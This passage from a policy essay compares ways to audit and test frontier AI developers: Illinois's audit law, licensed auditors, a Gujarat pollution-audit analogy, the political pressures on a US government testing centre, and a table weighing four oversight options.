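Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028, a year after the accord's deadlines. California and New York make large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but do not require an annual audit. California's legislature passed a bill with an audit requirement, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

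A legal requirement would stop a developer from abandoning audits after a bad one, as it could under the accord. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and a plant that failed to submit one risked losing its water and electricity. That threat gave plants a good reason to buy a report, but it didn't give auditors a reason to make the report accurate. Illinois will need to consider who chooses and checks the auditors as carefully as whether the audits happen.

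The proposed FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed verification bodies, whereas the accord lets a developer choose any auditor that it considers independent. Licensing would let officials reject auditors who lack the skill or have close ties to a developer. Officials could also withdraw the licence of an auditor that repeatedly missed serious faults, which would give auditors something to lose besides the client.

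Licensing alone would probably not be enough. Gujarat's regulator certified its auditors and could ban them, but it rarely learned which reports were false. It considered the audits so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. A body that licenses AI auditors would have to repeat some of their tests, which would require its own experts and access to the models. If developers could choose among licensed auditors, they would also have a reason to pick the most lenient one.

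### Who government testers answer to

Government testers don't need repeat business from the companies they test. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American testers have found safety problems before release and that developers then fixed them. But the testers depend on developers for access unless the law guarantees it. They also depend on politicians for their budgets and jobs, and sometimes for permission to publish.

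The American testing centre shows how much political dependence can matter. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the government planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

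By November the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials cited by ABC News. Critics feared the White House might change or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Neither report shows that anyone altered a result, but outsiders would struggle to tell, because the centre no longer published its results. Members of Congress had been asking since August why it had stopped.

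The White House has reasons to prefer good news about American models. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and said there was no second place in the race with China. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress voted to split it up in 1974, after critics argued that one body could not do both jobs well. A centre that answers to the White House could also be too harsh, for example if officials ordered extra tests for a company that had quarrelled with the president.

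Government car safety tests are less exposed to this kind of pressure. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't send it a specially strengthened one. The agency crashes the cars and publishes the results, and officials would find it awkward to hide a bad result for a car model they had promised to test. AI testers usually have to accept whatever version the developer gives them. At level 2 and above of the auditing framework, auditors check that the model they tested is the one customers use, and government testers could do the same.

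Congress could also give the centre a director with a fixed term, a multi-year budget and a deadline for publishing its results, though the testers could still withhold details that would help an attacker. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may simply want a competent tester, but the money would do more for the centre's independence if it didn't depend on the goodwill of the White House or AI companies.

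### How the four options compare

| | Skill | Access | Motive | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff who advise officials | High, especially on their own models | Deep at their own company, but they may not be free to share what they know | Help the public, but also protect their job and shares | Weak on anything that affects their employer | None: officials decide |
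| Rival companies | High, though they may share the developer's blind spots | Usually an API | Delay a competitor, or stay silent in return for silence | Free of the developer's money, but they profit from its failures | They can warn officials or publish |
| Auditors whom the developer hires | Varies, and few can audit the largest models | Potentially the deepest, if the contract allows it | Keep the client | Weak, but stronger if someone else assigns and pays them | They can refuse to approve |
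| Government testers | High in Britain, but many countries have no such body | Whatever developers or the law allow | Protect the public, but also please politicians and perhaps a future employer | Stronger towards companies than towards politicians | Little of their own: someone with legal authority has to stop a release |

The paid auditor's motive is probably the easiest of these to change, because in Gujarat the same firms became more honest when the rules changed. The task force could ask the six companies to pay their audit fees into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. This would be easiest to arrange before the companies sign their contracts, which they have promised to do by 31 December.
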